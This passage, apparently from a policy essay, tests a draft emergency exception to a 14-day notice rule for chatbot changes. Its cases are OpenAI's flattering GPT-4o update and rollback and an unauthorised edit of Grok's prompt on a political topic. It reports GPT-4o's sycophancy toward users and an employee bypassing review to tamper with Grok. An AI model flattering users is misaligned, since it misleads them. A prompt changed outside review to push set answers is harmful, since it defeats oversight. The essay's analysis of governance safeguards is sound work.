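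A developer that decides what counts as an emergency can invent one, just as a US agency can stretch a claim of good cause. The closed list limits the damage because a developer that falsely declares an emergency can make its model more restrictive for a while or bring back an older version, but can't give the model new aims. It could still cut off a customer that competes with it.

An outside judge would be more trustworthy, but waiting for approval would bring back the delay. The company could instead notify outside reviewers as it acts and let them reverse the change, much as the FDA can reject a stronger drug warning already in use. Outsiders can also misjudge an emergency, as the government may have done with Fable 5. Their powers also need a stated purpose and an end date, like those in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*.

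Without outside enforcement, the exception protects users from mistakes and from lone employees, but not from the people who run the company.

### April and May 2025 under a notice rule

A hypothetical law requires 14 days' notice before any change to how a chatbot behaves. The table shows how it would apply to GPT-4o and Grok, first without the draft exception and then with it.

| Change | Notice rule alone | With the exception |
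|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's new prompt, Sunday, April 27 | May 11 | Added lines allowed at once, until the rollback is complete |
| GPT-4o's rollback, Monday, April 28 | May 12 | Allowed at once, with a ruling within 14 days |
| Later retraining of GPT-4o | After 14 days' notice | Still needs notice and normal review |
| Edit to Grok's prompt, May 14 | Illegal without notice by April 30 | Still illegal |
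| Reversal of that edit | About May 28 | Allowed at once |

With the notice rule alone, some people would have used the flattering GPT-4o for up to 19 days instead of five. The rule would also have applied to the faulty update, but OpenAI would have been unlikely to announce that the update made the model flatter users. Notice might have helped if outsiders could have tried the new version during the two-week notice period.

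The rollback is the easy case because OpenAI had a reviewed version to return to and staff could cite the Model Spec's section on sycophancy, which the new version violated. The two approvers would only have had to check that the older version had every important safeguard.

The Sunday prompt is a harder case because it was new text. Willison (2025) described it as a temporary fix during the rollback, and the draft rule would treat it as one. The lines against flattery added nothing to what the Spec already required, so under the rule OpenAI could have added them until the old model was back. OpenAI also removed the instruction to match the user's tone, which turned out not to be the cause. For that change, staff should have had to show in a quick test that it helped.

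If the law had forbidden the new prompt altogether, users would have had stronger flattery for a day or two. Given how easily people misused Grok's prompt, a company could reasonably leave new prompt text off its list of emergency actions if it can roll back within a day, but not if its rollbacks take weeks.

After the rollback, OpenAI planned to refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. These changes served the existing Spec, but they would have produced a model that nobody had reviewed. The emergency was also over, because the older version was back in place. OpenAI could have given the 14 days' notice while it trained and tested the new model, so the notice might not have delayed the model.

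The edit to Grok meets almost none of the exception's conditions. Grok had no fault to correct, and making it give a particular answer on a political topic isn't on the list of allowed actions. But whoever made the edit had already bypassed one review and would presumably have ignored a notice rule as well.

By Thursday, May 15, xAI said it had investigated the edit to Grok and reversed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), so the edit lasted less than two days. A notice rule with no exception would have made the company wait two weeks to reverse a change that an employee could make in minutes by breaking the law.

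### Which parts have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for limiting what people may do in an emergency. Beanstalk had no such limits and lost nearly everything. The drug label rule has a strict limit, and there is little sign that people have abused it. GAO's audit of US regulations also provides good evidence that later review needs a deadline. Amazon's practice and simulations provide some support for rehearsal, though neither involved chatbots.

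The evidence for the two-person rule is weaker. Grok's history shows that one person can do harm, but nobody has shown that a second signature would have prevented it, and a colleague who trusts the first person may sign without looking. CrowdStrike shows that exceptions can be overused, but there is no case in which counting uses brought the overuse under control.

Forced ratification and the test with two uninformed colleagues are supported by argument but not by empirical evidence. A developer could easily try the colleague test on its past repairs by checking how often the two colleagues agree with each other and with the people who made each repair.

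The simulation in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* comes closest to testing a complete break-glass exception. Its rules for overriding automated systems made the distribution of harm less unequal, with little loss of efficiency. The simulation covered power cuts, heating and traffic signals, and engineers can define a safe state for these much more easily than for a conversation.
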